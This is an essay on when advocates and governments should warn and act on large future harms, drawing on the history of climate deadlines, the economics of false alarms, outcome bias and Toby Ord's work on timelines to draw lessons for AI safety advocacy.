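# Timing lessons for AI safety from climate and pandemic preparedness advocacy

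## What it means to warn or act too early or too late

People who warn of a large future harm have to choose when to speak, what to ask for and which work to do first. Climate campaigners and the public health specialists who prepare for pandemics have faced these choices for decades. Both groups have at times pushed for action too early or too late, or pushed for the wrong thing, and governments have also mistimed their responses. People in AI safety, a younger field that studies and tries to prevent the harm advanced artificial intelligence could cause, now face similar choices with far less experience.

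Some AI safety advocates do technical research to make AI systems reliably act as their developers intend. Others press for laws, independent testing and outside auditors. Still others want companies to slow down or stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, until safety research has caught up. They most fear a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that people can no longer stop.

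What advocates should do first depends partly on when AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive, and nobody knows that. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares two dates in *Broad Timelines*. If such AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as today. By 2035 all of them may have changed, along with public opinion about AI. Advocates who plan for 2028 therefore have reason to work with current officials and executives, while those who plan for 2035 have time to train students or found an institute. Ord's median estimate is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred, so he thinks people have to plan for both early and late arrival.

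### Preventing, coping and preparing

Climate and health specialists have terms for the different things people can do about a danger. A block of flats with bad wiring can illustrate them.

Mitigation means reducing the cause of a harm. In the flats, it means rewiring the building. In climate policy, Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Climate Change) Mitigation* entry uses the word for human action to cut greenhouse gas emissions or enhance the sinks, such as forests, that absorb them. For AI, it would include slowing the development of dangerous systems.

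Adaptation means reducing the damage from a harm that people do not fully prevent. Fire doors, for example, limit how far a fire spreads. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines adaptation in human societies as adjustment to the actual or expected climate in order to moderate harm or exploit opportunities (*AR6 SYR Annex I*).

Preparedness is capacity that people build before an emergency to use during one. Residents of a building, for example, hold fire drills and keep extinguishers in the hall. The United Nations disaster agency, UNDRR, includes contingency planning and stockpiles of equipment among the examples in its *Definition* of the term.

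A warning shot is an event that does limited harm and reveals a larger danger, such as a small kitchen fire during which the residents discover that the alarm does not work. A policy window is a short period in which attention makes normally impossible decisions possible. For example, in the week after the fire, the residents vote to pay for the rewiring they had rejected three years in a row. A warning shot may or may not open a policy window, and the window can close before anyone has a plan ready.

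### Five errors of timing

The same building can go wrong in five ways, each of which has a counterpart in climate or pandemic policy.

A *false deadline* is a date wrongly presented as the last moment to act, or one that passes without the predicted event. If the head of a residents' association announces that the flats will burn by Christmas and they don't, she will have trouble getting people to listen in January, even though the wiring is as bad as it was. Ord sees this danger in any AI forecast that names a single year. If that year passes without incident, the public may write off everyone who shared the concern.

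The *late second line* is the mistake of refusing to work on coping with a harm until prevention has visibly fallen short. Residents make it when they won't discuss fire doors for fear that the landlord will then drop the rewiring. Many climate advocates resisted adaptation for years because they feared it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

An *unfunded warning* is one that officials say they accept but do not pay to act on, like a building inspector's report that a landlord agrees with but files away without paying for repairs.

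*Waiting for proof* means refusing to accept a warning until the evidence is beyond dispute, while the harm keeps growing. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because experts also consider a quiet year credible. He argues that uncertainty about AI will probably last until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses remain.

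*Lapsed attention* is the error of letting reforms stop once a crisis has passed. For example, residents appoint fire wardens after a kitchen fire, but the wardens move away and nobody replaces them. Health officials call this pattern the cycle of panic and neglect.

A false alarm, meaning a warning that leads to costly action against a harm that proves mild or never comes, is not a timing error. The United States vaccinated millions of people in 1976 against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. Whether that was a mistake depends on what officials knew when they decided and on how much harm a pandemic would have done if they had not vaccinated.

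### The price of a false alarm and the price of a miss

Suppose a government can spend 1 unit of money on a protective programme that would avert a loss of 50 units, but does not know whether the harm will come. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the four possible results of this kind of choice, which with these numbers are as follows.

| Result | Government buys the programme | Harm comes | Bill |
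|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| False alarm | Yes | No | 1 |
| Miss | No | Yes | 50 |
| Correct rejection | No | No | 0 |

If the harm has probability *p*, doing nothing leads to an average loss of 50 × *p*, while the programme costs 1 whether or not the harm occurs. Buying the programme is therefore cheaper on average when *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. In general, the threshold is the programme's cost divided by the loss from the harm.

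At a probability of 5%, doing nothing costs 2.5 on average, so the programme, which costs 1, saves a net 1.5. It will also look wasted 19 times in 20. Suppose the government faces twenty unrelated dangers of this size and buys protection against each. It spends 20 and averts, on average, one loss of 50. Yet the chance that none of the twenty harms arrives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so more than a third of governments that chose correctly every time would appear to have wasted all their spending.

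The calculation depends on the probability of the loss and on how much of it the programme averts. A programme that averts only half of the loss is worth buying only if the probability is above 4%. If the true probability is 1%, the programme was a poor purchase even if officials sincerely believed the probability was 5%. Most real disputes about precaution are therefore about these two inputs, which the formula cannot determine. The calculation also leaves out what else the money could have bought.

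False alarms also make people stop listening, an effect the table omits. Roulston and Smith (2004) worked through Aesop's fable as a problem of this type in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, responding to a cry costs $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each causes a $600 loss. The ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his cries could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped believing him after two or three.

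Roulston and Smith then assume that people become less willing to respond as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, where the share of people who respond equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to issue warnings, the best threshold for a cheap precaution against a large loss rises to about 58%. That is close to the 60% threshold that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. The same formula would also give about 58% for the programme in the table, compared with 2% if everyone always complied.

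That is a very large change, and it rests on an assumed curve. Roulston and Smith concede that researchers have a poor understanding of how false alarms actually affect compliance. They also found that when events are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the average expense by less than 5%. The problem is also worse for some precautions than for others. An evacuation fails if people ignore it, but a stockpile works whether or not the public believed the warning that prompted it, although the next stockpile may be harder to fund. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to those who bear the costs. A forecast of a 10% chance is not a false alarm just because the event doesn't happen.

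Stephenson adds that a government may care more about avoiding a ruinous cost than about lowering its average cost, which favours more alarms. In his example, frost strikes on one day in thirty on average, and protection costs a tenth as much as the damage. A forecaster who wants the lowest average cost should give a false warning on about 8% of the frost-free days, but one who wants to minimise the cost of very bad months should accept about 23%. However, forecasting skill tends to fade as events become more extreme, and he also derives that for vanishingly rare events, warnings lower the average cost only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur. Both results concern repeated, independent events, so they apply only loosely to a catastrophe that might happen once.

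### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

The programme that looks wasted 19 times in 20 is a good decision that usually has a disappointing outcome. Decision analysts treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that "a decision is therefore a bet", which one should judge by the stakes and the odds. People outside the field find it hard to judge decisions this way.

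Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician knew the same odds in both versions of the case, but the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the man survived and −0.05 when they read that he died.

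Twenty students are a small sample, but the finding has held up. In a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. Participants rated decisions 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher when they turned out well than when they turned out badly. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

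A minister who pays for vaccines against a pandemic that never comes can be blamed even if the decision was sound, like a physician whose patient dies despite good care. Ministers who decline to pay escape criticism if no pandemic comes, so officials have a constant incentive to wait for proof.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey note that a bad result can reasonably raise suspicion when the person judging a decision doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and that a series of similar cases can teach people the true odds. A single case teaches very little, because a forecaster who gave a danger a 5% chance and one who gave it 0.5% would both have expected a quiet year. Critics therefore have to examine the probability stated at the time, the grounds for it, the cost, and whether anyone had a plan for stopping if the danger receded.

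The defence can also be abused, since anyone whose prediction fails can claim afterwards to have meant a 5% chance. Only people who stated that probability beforehand can fairly use it. An advocate who wrongly announced that disaster was certain by a fixed date set a false deadline, even if the precautions she asked for were worth taking.

### Which work to do first

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord asked which kinds of work to do early and which to leave until later. He used "existential risk" to mean dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

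His case for leaving work until later rests on what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or what would help, so work done closer to the event is better targeted. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may learn that the danger came from something else, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more.

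Against this he set several reasons to start early:

- Course setting: a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it turns sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills, influence and sound organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of later work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
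- Serial depth: some research has to proceed in stages, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

He concluded that people should first build the field and choose its direction, and do most of the specialised research nearer the time. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These figures are guesses, and he himself called for quantitative models. He also thought some early research was needed to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming too abstract to survive.

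The advice relied on an estimated date for human-level AI. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt considered how uncertainty about the date affects the advice in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). One more safety researcher adds little if AI comes late, because many people will have had time to work on the problem, but adds more if it comes soon, because few will have done so. People working today are also the only ones who can help if it comes soon.

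Cotton-Barratt roughly estimated the value of extra work on a "soon" case, within twenty years of 2015, relative to a "later" case, the five decades after that. He used estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he and Ord worked. In the median estimates, the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, present work was 1.5 times as well aimed at the soon case, and the later case had ten times the total resources. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work on the soon case about three times as valuable. A second model, which counted only how work attracts more work, favoured the later case by about half. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer, so the safest reading is that neither case should be neglected.

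He suspected that people would neglect the early case anyway, for a reason close to outcome bias. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving early, preparing for that will look foolish in retrospect in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste. Ord accepted the hedging argument and added it to his essay as a major reason for early specialised work.

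By 2026 the distant date in Ord's essay was much closer, and he had revised the balance between short and long projects without giving up the long ones. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first. He told Rob Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that governments still give too little weight to AI arriving soon. He worried that specialists, by contrast, might have gone past hedging against an early date and begun to bet on it.

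## Climate deadlines, from the 100-month countdown to the crossing of 1.5 °C

Politicians and campaigners have publicly set near-term deadlines for climate change for about twenty years. In October 2006 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, claimed that the world had "a window of only 10-15 years" to avoid catastrophic tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, shifts into a different state and does not readily shift back. Later deadlines were shorter and more exact. All had some scientific basis, so it is possible to trace how a careful estimate became a false deadline.

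### One hundred months

The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, started a countdown on 1 August 2008. Its researchers wrote in a technical note, *One Hundred Months* (2008), that after 100 months greenhouse gas concentrations would begin to pass a point at which it was "no longer likely" that people could avert potentially irreversible climate change. They also wrote, more bluntly, that the world could by then be past "the point of no return". A clock on the campaign's website counted down the seconds. Andrew Simms, the foundation's policy director, explained the countdown in a Guardian news story by Sample (2008), *'100 months' to stop overheating*, saying that everyone knew the problem was huge but there was "a missing ingredient of urgency".

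Journalists at Carbon Brief, a climate news site, worked through the calculation in *Can we estimate the tipping point into irreversible climate change?* (2012). The campaigners took their threshold of 400 parts per million of greenhouse gases from a 2006 analysis. Above that level, warming would probably not stay below 2 °C. They started from the concentration in 2007, assumed that emissions would grow by 3.3% a year, held other influences on the climate constant, and added 19 parts per million for feedbacks, such as melting ice, through which warming causes more warming. That was the lowest estimate from the eleven studies they drew on, which ranged up to 200, and a higher one would have brought the date forward. The threshold also depended on how greenhouse gases were counted. On the day of the launch, Sample reported that they already stood at about 430 parts per million by the UN experts'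 count, and that they needed to be held at 450.

The wording mattered even more than the inputs. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so an outcome whose probability falls from 67% to 65% is no longer "likely", though its chances are still much better than even. Few people who heard about a countdown to a point of no return would have guessed that it could mean so small a change. Joe Smith of the Open University signed an open letter marking the campaign's halfway point in 2012, yet he told Carbon Brief that he did not think the science "allows us to put a number on" when the climate passes a critical threshold. He considered any definition of dangerous climate change a political act, and thought politics was the right place for urgency.

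The countdown ended on 1 December 2016. Simms then asked leading climate scientists whether the world was still likely to stay below 2 °C, and none of them thought so. Bill McGuire of University College London said there was "not a cat in hell's chance". Their answers supported the countdown's narrow claim, though Simms had chosen whom to ask. They did not show that December 2016 was itself a turning point. Kevin Anderson, one of the scientists, believed that governments had given up a likely chance of staying below 2 °C many years earlier. That winter, Simms wrote in *Crossing the Carbon Rubicon* (2017) that nobody knows exactly at what point warming begins to feed on itself.

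The geographer Mike Hulme marked the same date with a critique, *Deadline-ism* (2016). He wrote that the climate had certainly not passed a tipping point that week, and that even if such thresholds exist, people cannot know when they reach them. He also noted that new dates had quickly replaced the old one. Researchers in Austria said that emissions had to start falling after 2020, and the climate scientist Michael Mann calculated that the world would reach 2 °C by 2036. Hulme objected to basing the reason to act on a claim to know the future. He would base it on care and duty, which do not expire.

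Heads of government set deadlines too. In October 2009, seven weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, addressed ministers from 17 countries which, as Alex Smith reported for LabourList, produced 80% of the world's emissions. In *We have fewer than fifty days to save our planet from catastrophe* (2009), an extract from the speech, Brown warned that without a deal it would be "irretrievably too late". He was right that a later treaty could not undo the damage from emissions already released, but he tied that point to a single meeting. The summit ended without a binding treaty, and negotiators carried on. They adopted the 2 °C target in Cancún a year later and a stricter one in Paris in 2015.

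### How "dangerous" warming became a date

The next deadline reached far more people and had a longer history. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Hulme, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces it through three translations, each of which made the danger easier to grasp and left out some of the uncertainty.

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define the word. Scientists proposed several ways to measure the danger, including the heat content of the oceans and the rise in sea level, and settled on global temperature. According to Simms, the economist William Nordhaus suggested 2 °C as an upper limit in 1975, and the Stockholm Environment Institute recommended the same maximum in 1990, while noting that damage might accelerate beyond 1 °C. European environment ministers adopted 2 °C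 in 1996. Simms describes it as a number that governments could agree on, a guardrail between dangerous and very dangerous change.

The 1.5 °C figure came later. Before the Paris conference, more than 70 scientists took part in a two-year review and advised governments to set the limit on warming as low as possible, though they considered the science on 1.5 °C less robust. At Paris, countries promised to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C. They also invited the IPCC to write a report on 1.5 °C, as Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* describes.

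The temperature target then became a carbon budget. Researchers had found that peak warming rises almost in a straight line with all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed total of emissions, however quickly people emit them.

The last step was to convert the carbon budget into time. In their October 2018 summary of the IPCC's *Special Report*, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) estimated how much carbon dioxide people could still emit from the start of that year, and put current emissions at 42 billion tonnes a year. Dividing the remaining budget by annual emissions gives the time left at that rate.

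| Chance of staying below 1.5 °C | How scientists measure global temperature | Remaining budget (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Years left at 42 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Air temperature everywhere | 420 | 10 |
| 50% | Air temperature everywhere | 580 | 14 |
| 66% | Air over land, water at the sea surface | 570 | 14 |
| 50% | Air over land, water at the sea surface | 770 | 18 |

The estimate nearly doubles depending on the chosen odds and temperature measure. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions is larger still, adding or subtracting up to 400 billion tonnes, or more than nine years at the 2018 rate. Online countdown clocks usually display a single figure. When George Hayes, a Cambridge master's student, looked at one in February 2021 for his essay *The climate emergency* (2021), it stood at 6 years and 333 days, which puts zero at the start of 2028,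 as does the first row of the table.

Researchers can also estimate the date without the budget, by extending the temperature trend forward. Allen and colleagues estimated that warming so far was about 1.0 °C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.2 °C, and was increasing by 0.2 °C a decade. They concluded that the world would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at that rate. In an April 2019 article, *Why protesters should be wary of '12 years to climate breakdown' rhetoric*, Myles Allen, a lead author, wrote that his best estimates led to a date around 2040. To reach 1.5 °C by 2030, warming would have to have been 1.2 °C in 2018 and rising by 0.25 °C a decade, which he considered well within the uncertainty.

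The range therefore ran from 12 to 34 years after 2018. Asayama and colleagues trace "12 years" to the lower end of that range. Protest banners did not use the 34-year figure.

The IPCC report also gives 2030 as a milestone for meeting a chosen warming target. In computer-modelled pathways that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot (time above the target before temperatures come back down), emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The report separately gives 2030 as the earliest likely date for passing 1.5 °C if nothing changes. Once both dates had been shortened to "12 years", few people could tell them apart.

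### Twelve years

On the day the IPCC published its special report, the Guardian ran a story by Watts (2018) headlined *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was more exact in his *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* (2018), saying that the world was running out of time and that half a degree "makes a world of difference", the report's main finding.

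Roz Pidcock, one of the drafting authors, told The ORB, an Oxford magazine, that the emphasis on 2030 was a surprise. She said people first spoke of twelve years left to halve emissions, which is close to what the report said, and later of twelve years to save the world. The US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used both versions. Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019) quotes her using the second: "The world is gonna end in 12 years if we don't address climate change".

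Activism surged in the months after the report. Pupils in many countries joined the school strikes that the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg had started, the group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in protest, and American politicians proposed a Green New Deal. In 2019 the UK parliament declared a climate emergency, and campaigners pressed cities, universities and schools to do the same. By December 2020 Guterres was calling on every country to declare one.

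### The case against deadlines, and the replies

Asayama and colleagues accepted that the countdown conveyed urgency better than degrees or tonnes, but they feared its effect on policy. Governments can keep a clock that runs on emissions from reaching zero either by cutting emissions or by changing what the clock counts.

The easiest change is to allow an overshoot, which moves the carbon budget's deadline from when the temperature first passes 1.5 °C to when it must return there, perhaps decades later. A riskier method is solar geoengineering, reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet while emissions continue. It could hold the temperature steady, but people would later have to remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. If they never did, the deadline would be postponed indefinitely. Asayama and colleagues thought a tight deadline makes it more tempting to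 put off the problem this way, citing psychological research on scarcity. People who are short of money or time concentrate on the shortage, neglect everything else and borrow on bad terms.

The same research led them to expect that if success meant hitting a number by a date, officials would favour policies that hit it and neglect whether those policies were just or durable. They also worried about emergency powers, because the word "emergency" does not specify a response and people with other aims can use it to justify authoritarian rules. Hayes, who shared this concern, concluded that the language of emergency is "a useful tool of mobilisation, not an approach to policy".

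Their most fundamental objection was the cry-wolf effect. Climate damage tends to come intermittently and gradually, so people who expect a cliff edge in 2030 won't see one and may stop believing climate scientists. Allen made the same point about the young people he had met on strike. He wrote that an extra quarter of a degree will not feel like Armageddon to most of them in 2030, "and what will they think then?" He had also heard from a colleague whose 11-year-old came home in tears after being told that civilisation might not last long enough for her to have children.

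A deadline can also allow too much time. Allen read the pathways as a reason to cut emissions at once, and warned that even immediate cuts might not succeed. The climate scientist Daniel Swain added that parts of the climate system may already have passed their tipping points (UCLA, *Daniel Swain in InsideClimate News*). Allen proposed a measure of urgency that does not expire, based on the carbon dioxide that today's teenagers may one day have to remove from the air. Each year of emissions adds about 40 billion tonnes, which would cost £8 trillion to remove at £200 a tonne.

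The best-known defence of the 12-year deadline came from the economist Gernot Wagner and the engineer Constantine Samaras, in a September 2019 New York Times article, *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?* They agreed that the deadline was scientifically wrong, since the world will not end in 2030, and quoted the climate scientist Kate Marvel: "Climate change isn't a cliff we fall off, but a slope we slide down." But they thought it was the right period for planning. A car sold in 2020 could still be on the road in 2040, and some American coal plants from the 1950s are still running, so replacing the stock of cars and power stations by mid-century means starting now. Ten to twelve years, they argued, is close enough to focus minds while leaving time for large changes to take effect.

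This defends "twelve years to halve emissions" but not "twelve years to save the world". Asayama and colleagues mainly had the second slogan in mind, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They still differ on whether campaigners can use the first slogan without the public hearing the second. The record of 2018 and 2019 favours the critics on that point, because the first slogan turned into the second within a few months.

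Defenders also credit the date with creating a movement. Even Hulme, in an interview with Grist (2025), acknowledged that the 1.5 °C target may have had "some mobilizing power initially". The countdown's share of the credit is hard to establish. Thunberg began her strike in August 2018, seven weeks before the IPCC published its report, so the slogan did not start the strikes, though it may have helped them spread.

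### What happens when people read a deadline

Critics often predicted that a deadline would make readers despair. Patrice Kohl of the University of Central Florida and her colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 people from an online panel, according to the university's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. Some participants read a news article with the 12-year message, some read an article denying that any such deadline existed, and a control group read neither.

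People who read about the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat than the control group did and were more willing to make it a government priority. They were also more confident that people could do something about it, individually and together, so the predicted despair did not appear in this experiment. The article that denied the deadline also raised that confidence, but it did not raise support for political action. Kohl's team measured reactions soon after people had read one article, so the results do not show whether readers grow cynical once the deadline passes.

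Another group of researchers explained why "12 years" spread so much further than "between 2030 and 2052". They compared warnings that give a date, such as "water shortages by 2046", with warnings that give the time left, such as "water shortages within 20 years". King's College London's *Why messaging matters with crises on the horizon* and a London Business School summary describe the work, which included four online studies and a field experiment. Headlines that gave the time left drew 25% more engagement. People were also more likely to donate to protect an endangered species when they read how long it had left. The threat felt closer because time seemed to be running out. But a phrase like "12 years" is out of date within a year, and Wagner and Samaras pointed out in 2019 that the figure was already 11.

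The largest test of climate messages included a deliberately frightening message but none with a deadline. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) showed each of 59,440 people in 63 countries one of eleven interventions or a control text. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) likens the design to a randomised trial in medicine. Everyone answered the same questions afterwards, which allowed a fair comparison. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task that paid for real trees.

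The effects were small. The best intervention for belief made climate change feel closer to home and raised the score by 2.3%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. The message designed to provoke negative emotions, the closest in the tournament to "doom", increased sharing the most, by 12.1%, but reduced the number of trees people worked for. No intervention increased tree planting, and the gains on other measures appeared mostly among people who were not sceptical to begin with.

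This supports both camps in part. A frightening message spreads, so it can bring a campaign attention, but it also made people less willing to do something dull and useful. The researchers tested single short exposures, which can't stand in for years of campaigning, so the result applies more to headlines than to movements. The finding about sceptics fits the view of Asayama and colleagues that alarm mostly reaches people who are already worried.

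Surveys are harder to interpret. *From detached to alarmed* reproduces results from Hickman and colleagues, who surveyed 10,000 young people in ten countries about climate change and found that 67% reported fear, 61% anxiety and 57% anger. These figures don't show how much of the reaction came from a slogan and how much from floods, heatwaves and news coverage. They also don't show whether fear leads to action, since the strikers were presumably among those who were afraid.

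None of these researchers tested what happens after a deadline passes. The best evidence is the 100-month clock, which ran out at the end of 2016. Within two years a new countdown had a much larger following, so the missed date did not prevent people from responding to the next one. This is only limited reassurance, because few people had followed the first clock and many of the 2019 strikers were in primary school when it stopped. Far more people will also be watching in 2030 than were in December 2016.

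### When the world reached 1.5 °C

The year 2024 was the first in which the average global temperature was more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. January 2025 was 1.75 °C above them despite La Niña, a natural pattern that usually cools the planet. One hot year does not mean that the world has missed the Paris goal. The IPCC judges warming over twenty years, and its range of 2030 to 2052 for reaching 1.5 °C did not refer to the first single year above that level, as Deceleration explained in 2018. But two studies that Grist discusses concluded that 2024 was not a fluke and that the world was probably entering a twenty-year period with average warming above 1.5 °C.

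If they are right, the campaigners who cited only the early end of the IPCC's range were closer on the date than the scientists' best estimate of 2040. But the campaigners were wrong about what the date meant, as no cliff edge appeared in 2024. Hulme told Grist that thresholds such as 1.5 and 2 °C are "just arbitrary numbers", and he feared that people who had learned to treat 1.5 °C as the limit of safety would now decide it was "game over" and lose interest.

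Climate scientists had begun preparing a different message well before then. In 2022 the IPCC described exceeding 1.5 °C as "almost inevitable" even with radical action, but said the world could return below it by the end of the century, according to Dialogue Earth. The 2018 report had already explained why the size of the excess matters. Allen and colleagues projected that the Arctic Ocean would lose all its summer sea ice about once a century at 1.5 °C and at least once a decade at 2 °C. Coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. They also found that passing 1.5 °C and coming back is more dangerous than levelling off there, because some losses, such as the disappearance of an ecosystem, may be permanent. These findings are the basis for saying that every fraction of a degree counts, a message that, unlike a countdown, has no expiry date.

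Governments then tried to agree on how to address overshoot at COP31, the 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya. The last draft of the main political decision acknowledged that temperatures were on course to overshoot 1.5 °C and that countries needed to limit the "magnitude and duration" of the overshoot. The draft kept references to capturing carbon but did not mention fossil fuels, and countries failed to adopt it, according to *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

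Asayama and colleagues foresaw something like this in 2019, when they wrote that overshoot would give policymakers a way to avoid the appearance of failure. A text that acknowledges the overshoot without naming its main cause fits that prediction well. But once warming is set to pass 1.5 °C, governments can still influence only how far it does so and for how long, and a text that ignored this would have been a worse guide to policy. After the talks broke down, Guterres warned, without giving a date, that the window to limit the overshoot was rapidly closing.

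## Why climate advocates resisted adaptation, and how that changed

Adaptation is the clearest case of a second line of defence that advocates took up late. If warming passes 1.5 °C, floods, droughts and heatwaves will get worse, and the number of people hurt will depend partly on how well they have adapted. Yet for roughly fifteen years after governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992, many climate advocates avoided the subject because they feared it would reduce interest in cutting emissions.

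### A definition that left adaptation out

In the 1980s, people who discussed climate policy treated adaptation as an important option, according to *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, a report from Arizona State University's ASU News. Adaptation lost ground in the following decade, partly because of the text of the 1992 convention.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. (2005) compared two definitions of climate change in *Misdefining “climate change”*. The IPCC's definition includes any change in climate over time, whether natural or caused by people. The UN climate convention's definition includes only change beyond natural variation that people cause by altering the composition of the atmosphere.

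Pielke explained why this matters with a thought experiment he used in class. The climate changes in exactly the same way in two worlds, in one because people burn fossil fuels and in the other because the Sun grows slightly stronger. In every class, someone first said that the second world needs no new policy because the cause is natural. Another student would reply that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and hurricane insurance. Usually somebody then suggested adaptation for the sunny world and emissions cuts for the fossil-fuel world, and Pielke asked why people in the fossil-fuel world should not have stronger houses too. The convention's definition draws attention to the cause of a storm, but the damage also depends on how well houses are built.

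Because of this definition, the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for projects under the convention, could cover only the additional harm due to human-caused warming. If a poor country wanted a $10 million flood barrier and warming accounted for a tenth of the flood risk, the fund could pay about $1 million. The country would have to work out that share and find other donors for the rest. At the UN talks in Buenos Aires in December 2004, the poorest countries complained that these rules put money set aside for them almost out of reach.

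The narrow definition also skewed cost-benefit comparisons between adaptation and mitigation. A flood barrier protects against storms that would have come anyway, but the definition excludes that benefit. Pielke noted that a 1996 IPCC report therefore discussed both the costs and benefits of mitigation, but only the costs of adaptation. Anyone who compares them this way will recommend adaptation only for the damage that emissions cuts fail to prevent.

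Pielke probably blamed the definition too much. The convention also obliges its members to prepare for adaptation and its richer members to help vulnerable countries pay for it, so officials who wanted to act had some basis for doing so. Advocates had their own reasons for avoiding the subject.

### The fear of giving up

In Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*, Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, recalled that "nobody talked about" adaptation. He said the topic was politically incorrect and people thought adapting meant giving up on mitigation. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University said others had portrayed adaptation as a sort of "selling out".

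The most prominent sceptic of adaptation was Al Gore, who later won a Nobel prize for his climate campaigning. In his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* he called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". In September 2008 The Economist reported that he had changed his mind. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told the magazine, adding that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The Economist likened adaptation, as environmentalists used to see it, to putting out a fire on the Titanic, which was desirable but less important than changing course.

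Their worry had a serious argument behind it. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency of insured people to take more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. Psychologists have looked for a similar effect, risk compensation, among drivers who wear seat belts, with mixed results. Similarly, residents who feel safe behind a flood barrier may see less reason to accept a higher petrol tax.

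Even Pielke accepted a local version of this argument. When a reader of his blog asked how strong New Orleans's sea defences should be, he replied that there was good reason not to build them as strong as possible, because that would encourage more people to settle in a vulnerable place. The advocates had a much broader fear, that protecting one place against floods would weaken the will to cut emissions everywhere.

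### Three reasons to lift the taboo

In *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, a February 2007 commentary in *Nature*, Pielke, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Sarewitz gave three reasons why the taboo could no longer hold.

Their first reason was that any effort to clean up the world's energy supply would take many decades to have a discernible effect on the climate. Pielke had already cited a 1998 study in which the climate scientist Tom Wigley ran a climate model with and without the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for rich countries. Wigley found that even if every country kept its promises, the treaty's influence would be "undetectable for many decades". A family on a flood plain in 2007 could not expect emissions cuts to protect it from floods in 2020.

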